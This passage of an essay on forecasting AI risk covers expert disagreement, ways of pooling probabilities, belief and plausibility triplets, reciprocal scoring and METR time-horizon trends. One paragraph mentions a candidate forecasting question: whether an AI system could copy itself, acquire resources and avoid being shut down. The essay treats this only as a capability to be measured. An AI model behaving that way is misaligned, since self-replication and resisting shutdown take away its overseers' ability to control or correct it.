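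| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These figures allow a rough check of coverage if we treat each group as one forecaster and each figure as the probability of a result at least that good or that early. An 80% interval leaves out the top 10%, so it excludes any result given a probability below 10%. The superforecasters' intervals therefore contained one of the four results, and the experts' contained three.

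Well-calibrated 80% intervals would miss at least three of four independent results only about 3% of the time. But these results are far from independent, because improvements in the same AI models produced all of them. If the four intervals could only hit or miss together, well-calibrated ones would miss all four results 20% of the time. The record is decent evidence that the superforecasters underestimated progress up to 2025. It is weaker evidence that their intervals are generally too narrow, since they could correct the underestimate by shifting their intervals without widening them.

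The tournament also doesn't test probability ranges, because the participants gave single probabilities and quantiles. It shows how well precise forecasts did on a fast-moving subject. Someone who had given ranges of 0.02 to 0.3 for the same results would have looked wiser afterwards, but so would anyone who had given the uninformative range of 0 to 1.

The institute's newer panel started in the summer of 2025, so it has a shorter record. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That continues the pattern from the tournament, though about half of all results should land above even a well-calibrated median. The share of results above the panel's 90% quantiles would tell us more, particularly on questions that don't all depend on the same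 few models.

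## Can disagreement among experts be turned into a range?

Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament each gave single probabilities, but their answers look like a range when placed side by side. If one expert gives E a probability of 0.2 and another gives it 0.6, a reader can report "0.2 to 0.6", although neither expert holds that opinion.

Two experts who disagree have each chosen a probability and think the other is mistaken, whereas a single forecaster who gives a range has not chosen one value within it. Whether a third person, such as a minister, should adopt the range between the experts' probabilities as her own credal set depends on why they disagree.

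### How far apart are the experts?

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, defined as a population below 5,000, and the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of people within a five-year period. The table gives each group's median.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
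|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

Whether the groups disagree more about the near or the distant future depends on the measure. For extinction, the ratio of their median forecasts falls from 200 in 2030 to about 8 in 2100, while the difference grows from 0.02 to 2.6 percentage points.

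The spread inside each group was larger still. Among superforecasters who gave a nonzero answer, the highest probability of extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. Some of this spread may be noise from people who rarely think about tiny probabilities. The public's median estimate for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to less than one in ten million when the organisers asked for odds instead of percentages and gave examples of very unlikely events.

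In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) consider why months of discussion changed so few minds. They think this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing weak evidence about the future as ideal reasoners would, but less so if they were looking for confirmation of what they already thought, with little risk of soon being proved wrong. The people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they also overestimated other people's long-run forecasts. If this explanation is right, part of the spread in forecasts comes from the forecasters' habits rather than from gaps in the evidence.

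The spread is also wide in the institute's newer panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts for the probability that, by 2040, AI will solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. The median was 60%. A quarter of the experts said less than 30% and another quarter said more than 81%. The middle 80% of answers ran from 10% to 95%.

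For dates and amounts, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asks each expert for quantiles, so analysts can separate each person's own uncertainty from the disagreement between people. It attributes 49% of the total variation to individual uncertainty and 51% to disagreement. Each would contribute half of the combined variance if, for example, two experts' central dates for a milestone were 20 years apart and each expert's forecast had a standard deviation of 10 years.

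An expert's own uncertainty is easy to confuse with disagreement between experts. In the wave of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that, if most panellists come to agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, the median expert expects that agreement by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The years from 2039 to 2065 appear to describe a typical expert's own uncertainty, and disagreement between experts would be additional.

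Some disagreement about catastrophe comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked about the two separately. The median expert forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2100, again meaning the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years, was 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Two people who accepted both figures, and chose a figure between them for any intermediate progress, could differ on the overall chance of catastrophe by at most a factor of five, however much they disagreed about speed. In the tournament, even the middle half of the experts' answers on extinction spanned a factor of nearly 50, so different views about speed probably explain only part of the disagreement.

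Differing definitions widen the range further. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, which summarises a study of 272 experts, counts an outcome as catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or intangible harm on a similar scale. For 18 of 24 kinds of risk, those experts put the chance of such an outcome within five years above 10%. They agreed much less about which risks mattered most. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% of experts put them among their top three concerns. Anyone who collects "probabilities of AI catastrophe" without checking how each survey defines the word will get a very wide range and learn little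 from it about the state of the evidence.

### Reducing two answers to one

An analyst who wants a single number can pool the experts' answers, such as probabilities of 0.001 and 0.25 for an existential catastrophe caused by AI. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) uses these figures for the sceptical and the concerned forecasters, respectively, in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

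The arithmetic mean of the two probabilities is 0.1255. For the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), takes the square root of their product and converts the result back to a probability. The odds are about 0.001 and 0.333, so the pooled odds are about 0.0183 and the pooled probability is about 0.018. The last column gives the results if the sceptics' probability is instead one in a million.

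| Method | With 0.001 and 0.25 | With 0.000001 and 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Full range | 0.001 to 0.25 | 0.000001 to 0.25 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.126 | 0.125 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.018 | 0.0006 |

If the sceptics lower their forecasts from 0.001 to 0.000001, the arithmetic mean barely changes, because the two numbers differ by less than 0.001, but the geometric mean falls by a factor of about 30. If a single participant gives a probability of exactly zero, as some did in the tournament, the geometric mean is zero regardless of the other forecasts.

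The arithmetic mean suits an analyst who thinks that one of the two groups is right and that each is equally likely to be. The geometric mean has a different advantage, which statisticians call *external Bayesianity*. If both groups learn something new and agree on how strongly it counts, the analyst gets the same answer whether she pools their forecasts before or after they revise them. Suppose they see evidence that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. The geometric mean rises to 0.052 in either order. The arithmetic mean becomes 0.30 if she pools first and 0.25 if the groups revise first. These differ because the evidence should also make her trust the concerned group more, and averaging the revised forecasts with equal weights does not account for this.

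The two pooled figures differ by a factor of seven. A reader who sees only one of them can't tell that the groups disagreed, since two groups that both said 0.018 would produce the same result.

### When is the whole spread a credal set?

Reporting the full range, 0.001 to 0.25, avoids having to choose a pooling rule. The range is a defensible credal set if the shared evidence permits each answer in it. The experts must therefore have answered the same question, with the same definition and deadline, and have seen roughly the same evidence. Their answers must be honest probabilities, and the reader must have no good reason to trust one more than another. She must also accept the disputed premise that she should keep every opinion her evidence doesn't exclude. If she thinks one group has made a mistake, its answer doesn't belong in her set.

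These conditions are hard to meet with a large panel, because the full range depends only on the lowest and highest forecasts. Suppose 19 experts give a probability of 0.01 and a twentieth gives 0.5. The arithmetic mean is about 0.035 and the geometric mean of odds about 0.013, but the range is 0.01 to 0.5. Without the twentieth expert, the range would be the single value 0.01.

A single expert's answer can then decide policy. If a safeguard costs 5 and would prevent a loss of 100 in a catastrophe, a government using the worst-case rule adopts it once the upper probability exceeds 0.05, so one expert in a thousand can cause its adoption by answering 0.06.

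The full range also can't shrink when more experts join. If answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected gap between the highest and lowest of n answers is (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 0.67 for 5 experts and 0.96 for 50. A credal set should narrow as the evidence improves, but this one widens as more experts are surveyed.

Analysts can limit the influence of outliers by reporting the middle half of the answers. For extinction by 2100, this gives a range of 0.25% to 12% among the tournament's experts. The range describes the panel usefully, but it depends partly on who was chosen, and the excluded top and bottom quarters may include the best-informed people. Survey wording can also change the range. Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how they asked.

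When several outcomes are connected, the analyst should keep each expert's answers together. If the experts are coherent, their distributions form a credal set with coherent bounds, but statistics calculated separately for each outcome may not be coherent. Suppose three experts each assign a probability of 0.8 to one of three possible dates and 0.1 to each of the others, and each favours a different date. The median for every date is 0.1, so the medians add up to 0.3 instead of 1. Murphy and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting averages when a question divides the future into scenarios. On average, their experts gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance, which leaves 49% for the moderate scenario.

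### Belief and plausibility

In a policy brief that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published in May 2026, Lohn proposes that policymakers keep asking experts for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it. He thinks that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance, and that ignorance dominates when the subject is AI catastrophe.

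He explains the idea with a six-sided die. You have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the other three.

- *Belief* is the strength of the evidence in favour. Only one face certainly has a star, so the belief that a star will come up is 1/6.
- *Plausibility* is what remains after subtracting the evidence against. Two faces certainly have no star, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6.
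- A reasonable *probability* is 1/3, because one in three of the faces you have seen has a star.

An expert's opinion about catastrophe is written as a *triplet* of numbers, [C, N, I], that add up to 1. C is her certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is her certainty that it won't, and I is her ignorance. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief equals C, and plausibility equals C + I, or 1 − N. The range of 0.2 to 0.6 for E therefore becomes [0.2, 0.4, 0.4]. For one expert and one event, a triplet contains the same information as a probability range.

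Lohn calculates the probability from a triplet as C/(C + N). Very different triplets can therefore give the same probability:

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

Suppose two experts each give catastrophe a 25% probability. The first thinks she knows everything relevant, while the second has almost no evidence either way. A minister who hears only "25%" from both would miss this difference, which matters for deciding whether to pay for more research.

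Lohn also shows that two groups can have the same degree of belief in catastrophe while their probabilities differ by a factor of 250. The sceptics' 0.001 could come from [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's 0.25 from [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], where the three numbers are belief in catastrophe, belief against it and uncertainty. The groups would then differ only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much is unknown. He presents this as a mathematical possibility, but thinks the two groups' arguments suggest that their beliefs did differ.

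The formula for probability divides the ignorance between catastrophe and no catastrophe in the same ratio as the evidence. That is natural for the die if the unseen faces resemble the seen ones, but there is much less reason to do it for the second expert in the table, whose evidence amounts to only 0.004 of the total. Dividing the ignorance equally would give that expert a probability of 0.499 instead of 0.25. The formula also gives a probability of 1 to an expert who reports [0.25, 0, 0.75], meaning some evidence for catastrophe and none against, even though 0.75 of the total is ignorance.

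High plausibility can also mislead. An outcome is highly plausible in this sense whenever nobody has evidence against it, so a belief of 0.001 with a plausibility of 0.997 is nearly the vacuous range from 0 to 1. Lohn expects that ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and lead to stronger policies.

### Combining two experts

The theory behind these terms, developed by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, includes *Dempster's rule* for merging independent sources. Lohn demonstrates it on two imaginary experts who put the probability of catastrophe at 15% and 20%. An analyst who considers each expert only 30% reliable multiplies their probabilities by 0.3 and assigns the remaining 0.7 to ignorance, which gives [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] for expert A and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7] for expert B. The rule then multiplies every part of one triplet by every part of the other.

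| | B: catastrophe, 0.06 | B: none, 0.24 | B: ignorance, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: catastrophe, 0.045 | 0.0027 | 0.0108 (conflict) | 0.0315 |
| A: none, 0.255 | 0.0153 (conflict) | 0.0612 | 0.1785 |
| A: ignorance, 0.7 | 0.0420 | 0.1680 | 0.4900 |

Where one expert has evidence for an outcome and the other is ignorant, the product counts towards that outcome. The three products for catastrophe add up to 0.0762, and those for no catastrophe to 0.4077. In two cells the experts contradict each other, and these products add up to 0.0261. Dempster's rule discards them and divides everything else by 1 − 0.0261, which gives [0.078, 0.419, 0.503] for catastrophe, no catastrophe and ignorance. Yager's rule adds the conflict to ignorance instead and gives [0.076, 0.408, 0.516]. The two results are close because the conflict is small.

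The combined belief in catastrophe, 0.078, is higher than either expert's own because each adds independent evidence for it. Combining the experts' evidence also lowers the plausibility from about 0.75 to 0.58, because each adds evidence against catastrophe too.

The result of Dempster's rule depends heavily on how the analyst treats the probability that each expert doesn't assign to catastrophe. If she assigns all of it to ignorance, the experts at 15% and 20% have a combined belief of 0.32 and a plausibility of 1. If she assigns all of it to no catastrophe, belief and plausibility are both 0.042. When the sceptics' 0.001 is combined with 0.25, the first method gives a belief of about 0.25 and a plausibility of 1, while the second gives 0.0003 for both, which is lower than even the sceptics' figure.

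Independence is also a strong assumption for experts who have read the same papers. For example, counting one forecaster twice by combining [0.2, 0.4, 0.4] with a copy of itself narrows the range for E from 0.2–0.6 to about 0.24–0.43, even though the copy adds no information.

For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn recommends *logarithmic pooling*. With equal weights, the analyst multiplies the two experts' values for catastrophe and takes the square root, does the same for the other two parts, and rescales the results to add up to 1. For the two experts in the table, this gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.7]. When neither expert assigns any weight to ignorance, the method is the same as taking the geometric mean of odds, and it has the same problem with zeros. A fully confident expert, [0.2, 0.8, 0], and a fully ignorant one, [0, 0, 1], can't be pooled this way because all three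 products are zero. Dempster's rule sensibly returns the confident expert's triplet for this pair.

#### Zadeh's two doctors

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh raised the best-known objection to Dempster's rule in the 1980s. In his example, two doctors examine a patient. The first is 99% sure of meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%. The second is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. The tumour is the only diagnosis to which both give any weight, and the product of their weights is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the remaining 0.9999 as conflict and rescales the 0.0001 to 1. The tumour becomes certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

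Yager's rule assigns the tumour a belief of 0.0001 and leaves 0.9999 as ignorance, which seems a fairer account of two doctors who contradict each other. Dempster's rule also gives a sensible answer if the doctors allow for being wrong. If each is 90% reliable, the combined belief is only about 1% for a tumour and about 47% each for meningitis and concussion. The absurd result therefore arises only when the sources leave no room for error. Multiplying the doctors' probabilities as independent evidence would produce the same result.

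Dempster's rule can hide disagreement about AI catastrophe. Suppose each expert reports a triplet: belief that a catastrophe will happen, belief that it won't, and ignorance. If one expert reports [0.99, 0.01, 0] and another [0.01, 0.99, 0], the rule gives [0.5, 0.5, 0]. The analyst would tell the minister that the probability is one half, with no ignorance, even though the only two experts flatly disagree.

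Lohn warns against always treating belief and plausibility as lower and upper bounds on probability, because combining conflicting evidence can break that interpretation. Although a triplet from one expert can be read as a probability range, a combined triplet often can't. In Lohn's example, Dempster's rule produces 0.042 from 15% and 20%, and the resulting "range" contains neither expert's probability.

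He acknowledges other limits. Different rules give different and sometimes strange answers, and no rule suits every case. Experts still have to put numbers on something that may be unknowable, and they have had less practice with belief than with probability. But they may find it easier to judge whether a source is reliable than whether its claim is true, as jurors do with witnesses. He sees the method mainly as a way to think and communicate more clearly about risk, with accuracy second.

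### What would a good score for a triplet be?

A reader choosing between two experts' triplets still needs to know which deserves more trust. Since a triplet for one event is a range in another notation, the impossibility theorems apply to it, and Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler's version covers belief functions explicitly. Applying the Brier score to C/(C + N) gives both of the triplets that yield 0.25 a score of 0.0625 if no catastrophe happens and 0.5625 if one does, so the stated ignorance has no effect. Scoring only the better end of the range, as before, favours whoever claims the most ignorance. A good score would penalise an expert both for claiming ignorance she doesn't have and for hiding ignorance she does have, but a score based on one outcome can't do both.

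Observing many outcomes helps only a little in estimating a source's reliability, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. Suppose a source knows the answer 80% of the time and guesses correctly in half of the remaining cases. It will be right 90% of the time, the same as a source that knows the answer 90% of the time and is always wrong otherwise. To infer reliability from a record, a scorer has to assume how often a source that doesn't know the answer guesses correctly.

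A scorer could test the ignorance figure more directly by checking how an expert's forecast changes as evidence arrives. Turning over an unseen face of Lohn's die either raises the belief in a star from 1/6 to 2/6 or lowers its plausibility from 4/6 to 3/6. It never lowers the belief or raises the plausibility. An expert who gives E [0.2, 0.4, 0.4] this year and [0.1, 0.7, 0.2] next year has lowered her belief from 0.2 to 0.1, so some of what she first counted as evidence for E has not held up. The scorer could record how often this happens across many questions. The check would need to take into account the size of the ignorance figure, because an expert who starts at [0, 0, 1] can never fail it, and make some allowance for experts who discover that a source was wrong.

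## How can ranges be compared before the outcome is known?

We will know by the start of 2029 whether E happened, but many questions about AI won't have an answer for decades. If AI causes human extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. A score that arrives in 2100 also gives today's forecasters little reason to work hard. To compare ranges on such questions, we need something we can observe much sooner.

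### Predicting another group's median

The opinions of other skilled forecasters can substitute for the missing outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes recruiting people with strong forecasting records, dividing them into two groups that can't communicate, and asking everyone to predict the other group's median forecast. The closer a forecaster gets to that median, the larger her prize.

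The method relies on forecasters expecting each other to aim for the truth. Karger and colleagues imagine asking Anna, Bob and Charlie how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three agree. Any of these answers can be stable, because nobody gains by being the only one to change. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and expect the same modelling to lead them to her answer, only 500 million is stable. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the most accurate answer a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it.

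Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical argument in which each forecaster receives a noisy private signal of the true value and wants to be both right and close to the average report. If she has no other information, her signal is her best guess of both the true value and everyone else's average, so she reports it.

This fails if everyone also knows the same public estimate. Suppose a forecaster's honest opinion lies halfway between her own signal and the public estimate. She expects the average report to be closer to the public estimate than her opinion is, because the other forecasters lean towards it too. If they all care equally about the truth and the prize, each gives her own signal a weight of one third instead of one half. If they care only about the prize, the weight falls to zero and everyone repeats the public estimate. Forecasters of advanced AI have many published figures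 to converge on.

Private information causes a similar problem. A forecaster who has read an obscure article has an incentive to ignore it if she thinks the other group hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But whoever finds it must also persuade enough teammates to move the median.

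### Two tests of reciprocal scoring

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including oil prices, temperatures and COVID-19 cases. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. In the first, the most accurate forecasters won prizes. In the second, the prizes went to those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the third, a lottery decided the winners. The table gives the median error in each group, measured in standard deviations from the lottery group's average; lower scores mean smaller errors.

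| Group | Error of the middle forecast | Error across five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Scored on the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the middle forecast, reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring on the outcome, and both did better than the lottery. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder, at least on short-term questions with plenty of data.

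The error measure in the second column is faulty because it penalises any honest spread. It adds up the squared distances between the true value and a person's 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. If a day reaches 75 degrees, someone who gave 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 has an error of 1,125, while someone who gave 80 for all five percentiles has an error of only 125. The quantile losses behind the interval score do not have this fault. The reciprocal group's higher error seems to show that reciprocal scoring produces worse intervals, but part of it may only reflect their width, since the group's typical interval was wider than the outcome group's on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on the other two.

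For the second test, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, and how 13 policies would change those numbers. The teams worked separately in the summer of 2020 but ranked the policies similarly. For deaths in 2020, the correlation between their rankings was 0.83 at the median. It was lower at the percentiles that matter most for comparing intervals, at 0.60 for the 25th and 0.74 for the 75th.

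The teams agreed with one another, but their forecasts of deaths were too low. Their median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000 and their 95th percentile was 300,000, but the country had recorded almost 317,000 by the end of September. Their ranking of policies was more accurate. Later studies also found that banning large gatherings and tracing contacts did relatively little, but they found only weak evidence for a stay-at-home order, which the teams had ranked as the most effective single policy.

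After the tournament, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven had sometimes reported something else, which differed by about 15% on average. Seven people said they had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate.

### Would an honest range lose?

Suppose a platform asked forecasters for a lower and an upper probability and penalized each bound by its squared distance from the other group's median for that bound. The impossibility theorems wouldn't rule this out, because the forecaster is predicting two numbers instead of one yes-or-no outcome. If she reports her honest range for E, 0.2 to 0.6, and the other group's median bounds are the same, she loses nothing. If their median bounds are 0.3 and 0.5, she loses 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If they all give a point forecast of 0.4, she loses 0.2² + 0.2²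 = 0.08.

Reciprocal scoring therefore penalises an honest range whenever its bounds differ from the panel's. A forecaster who expects the panel to be more confident than she is has an incentive to narrow her range, and one who expects it to be vaguer has an incentive to widen hers. If everyone reports the vacuous range, from 0 to 1, they all receive a perfect score without doing any work. Anna's example offers little protection against this, because careful people who study extinction don't converge on one answer.

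The score also depends on who is on the panel. The superforecasters and AI experts in the 2022 tournament had very different median forecasts for extinction, so a forecaster who wants the prize should aim for her own panel's median. The participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-run forecasts, so they would have scored worse under reciprocal scoring whether or not they were right about AI.

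Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the method as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores and for judgements such as how informative a question is, or how much a precaution would reduce a risk. These uses seem safer than treating the panel's median as a stand-in for the truth about 2100.

### Peer prediction

*Peer prediction* methods score answers against other people's answers, and not all of them reward agreement. In *Bayesian truth serum*, which the economist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, respondents choose an answer and predict how many others will choose each option. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted. People who hold an opinion usually expect it to be more common than other people do, so each respondent expects her true answer to score best.

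A platform could use this method to ask forecasters how wide a range the evidence supports. Suppose 30% say that the evidence on extinction supports only a wide range and 70% say that it supports a single number, while the group had predicted 20% and 80%. The loss for each answer is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its predicted share to its actual share. Forecasters who answered "wide range" have a loss of −0.41, which is a gain, and those who answered "single number" have a loss of 0.13.

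But the standard argument for honesty assumes that respondents began with the same probabilities and differ only in what they have learned since. A forecaster who gives a range because she has no such starting probabilities doesn't fit that assumption. Another limitation is that the method tests only whether people are sincere, and a whole group can sincerely hold a range that the evidence doesn't support.

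### Sceptics and concerned forecasters

A scorer can also ask forecasters which earlier events would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried this in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The 11 concerned participants were all subject experts, whom the researchers found through staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the wider effective altruism community.

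The participants forecast the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks they read background material, argued on an online forum and held video calls in pairs, where each person had to summarise the other's view. Sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and concerned participants spent a median of 31.

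| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even this small change had little to do with the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025) is the peer-reviewed version.

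Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for nearer-term questions and turned the most promising into forecasts. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations, so a yes would worry them. The concerned group would be reassured by a no, because those abilities would not have appeared despite several years of progress. But the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

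Most of the other informative questions mattered mainly to one group. For the concerned group, these were about progress in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The questions that mattered to the sceptics were about new lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic growth and progress in many AI capabilities would not change either group's forecasts much.

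At least half of each group had some question that was 5% to 10% as informative as an oracle who could reveal whether the catastrophe will happen. In the report's illustration, a concerned participant gives the catastrophe a 25% chance and some early event a 20% chance. Her forecast of the catastrophe would fall to 6.2% if the early event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. Her expected squared revision is therefore 0.2 × 0.188² + 0.8 × 0.047², or about 0.009. Her expected total by the time the catastrophe question is settled is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19, so the early event accounts for about 5% of it.

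#### Why no single question closes the gap

A coherent forecaster expects her revised probability to equal her current one on average. If two coherent forecasters agree on the chance of an early event, they must therefore expect the difference between their forecasts to stay the same on average once they learn whether it happened. The difference can shrink on average only if they disagree about how likely the event is.

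Suppose, with invented numbers, that a concerned forecaster gives the outcome a 25% probability and a sceptic gives it 1%. She thinks a dangerous capability is 80% likely to appear, and would move to 29% if it did and 9% if it didn't. He thinks it is 20% likely to appear, and would move to 4% if it did and 0.25% if it didn't. She expects the 24-point gap between them to shrink to about 22 points, and he expects it to shrink to 12. Each expects their own forecast to stay the same on average and the other's to move closer.

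The Forecasting Research Institute similarly argues that if a single question could be expected to settle a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

The groups were much closer on other questions. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Over the next thousand years, the median sceptic put the chance of severe harm from AI at 30%, and the median concerned participant put it at 40%. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Much of the width of a range made from the two groups' forecasts for 2100 therefore reflects disagreement about timing.

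Most of the nearer-term questions will have answers in 2030. A scorer can then check which group was more accurate and whether participants revise their forecasts in response to evidence as they said they would. The second check doesn't show whether those revisions are right.

### Three trends in METR's time horizon

Rival views are easier to test against each other when they lead to different predictions about something researchers measure regularly, such as METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced.

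The estimated rate of growth depends on which years the analyst includes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and 131 days since 2023. METR's original series, which began in 2019, gives 207 days. A forecaster who doesn't know which trend will continue can put all three in her credal set. If the doubling time is T days, a horizon of 12 hours grows after t days to

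12 × 2^(t/T) hours.

In February 2026, METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, was roughly twelve hours. The results below are approximate because the starting value and the doubling times come from different editions of METR's data.

| Doubling time | Days until the horizon reaches 16 hours | Horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 37 | 206 hours |
| 131 days | 54 | 83 hours |
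| 207 days | 86 | 41 hours |

After a year, the fastest trend is five times as high as the slowest, so an accurate measurement could help to choose between them. But METR's measurements are unreliable above 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried that warning since 8 May 2026, 77 days after it added Opus 4.6. The three trends had not moved far apart by then, giving about 22, 18 and 15.5 hours.

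A harder set of tasks would help in judging which trend has continued. Version 1.1 has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or longer, and METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* already called it nearly saturated. METR's tracker still used it in August 2026. In April, METR published early results from MirrorCode, a separate benchmark on which AI agents completed coding tasks that would take a person weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program. These results suggest long horizons on some kinds of work, but they don't extend the old series, so it's hard to tell from them which trend has continued.

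#### Which trends belong in the set?

METR prefers exponential trends because they fit its data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than straight lines or hyperbolas. It doesn't fit an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and small changes in the data could produce very different ceilings. This is a sensible reason not to estimate a ceiling, but it doesn't show that growth will continue at the same rate.

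*METR time horizons now 10x/year* (2026) estimates that time horizons have recently grown about ten times a year, compared with about three times a year before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing. If the horizon grows at the fast rate for six months and then at the slow rate, it reaches about 66 hours after one year and 197 after two. A steady trend that also reaches 66 hours after one year would reach 360 after two. A single result at one year therefore can't distinguish these trends, however accurate it is.

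In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a METR employee reports that forecasts for the whole of 2026, made in mid-January, already seemed much too conservative in February. The longest horizon ever measured can't fall, barring corrections, so an early record can prove a forecast for December too low, but it usually takes until December to prove one too high.

### Keep every trend or discard some?

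Suppose, with invented numbers, that E has a probability of 0.2 if the slow trend continues, 0.45 if the middle one does and 0.6 if the fast one does. The forecaster's range is then 0.2 to 0.6. In February 2027, a measurement on a new set of tasks gives a horizon of 160 hours. Assume the measurement error, counted in doublings, is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, so errors of up to a factor of two are common.

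The result is 0.36 doublings below the fast trend, 0.95 above the middle one and 1.97 above the slow one. A trend that misses by d doublings has a likelihood proportional to e^(−d²/2). The middle trend is therefore 68% as likely as the fast one to produce this result, and the slow trend is 15% as likely.

| Treatment of the trends | Before the result | After the result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep each as a separate member of the set | 0.20–0.60 | 0.20–0.60 |
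| Discard any less than a fifth as likely as the best | 0.20–0.60 | 0.45–0.60 |
| Allow any weights of at least 5% on each | 0.23–0.57 | 0.33–0.59 |
| Give all three equal weight at the start | 0.42 | 0.51 |

If she keeps the trends separate, her range doesn't change. She learns from the result which trend is more likely to be right, but each trend still implies the same thing about E. This is the belief inertia that Vallinder described.

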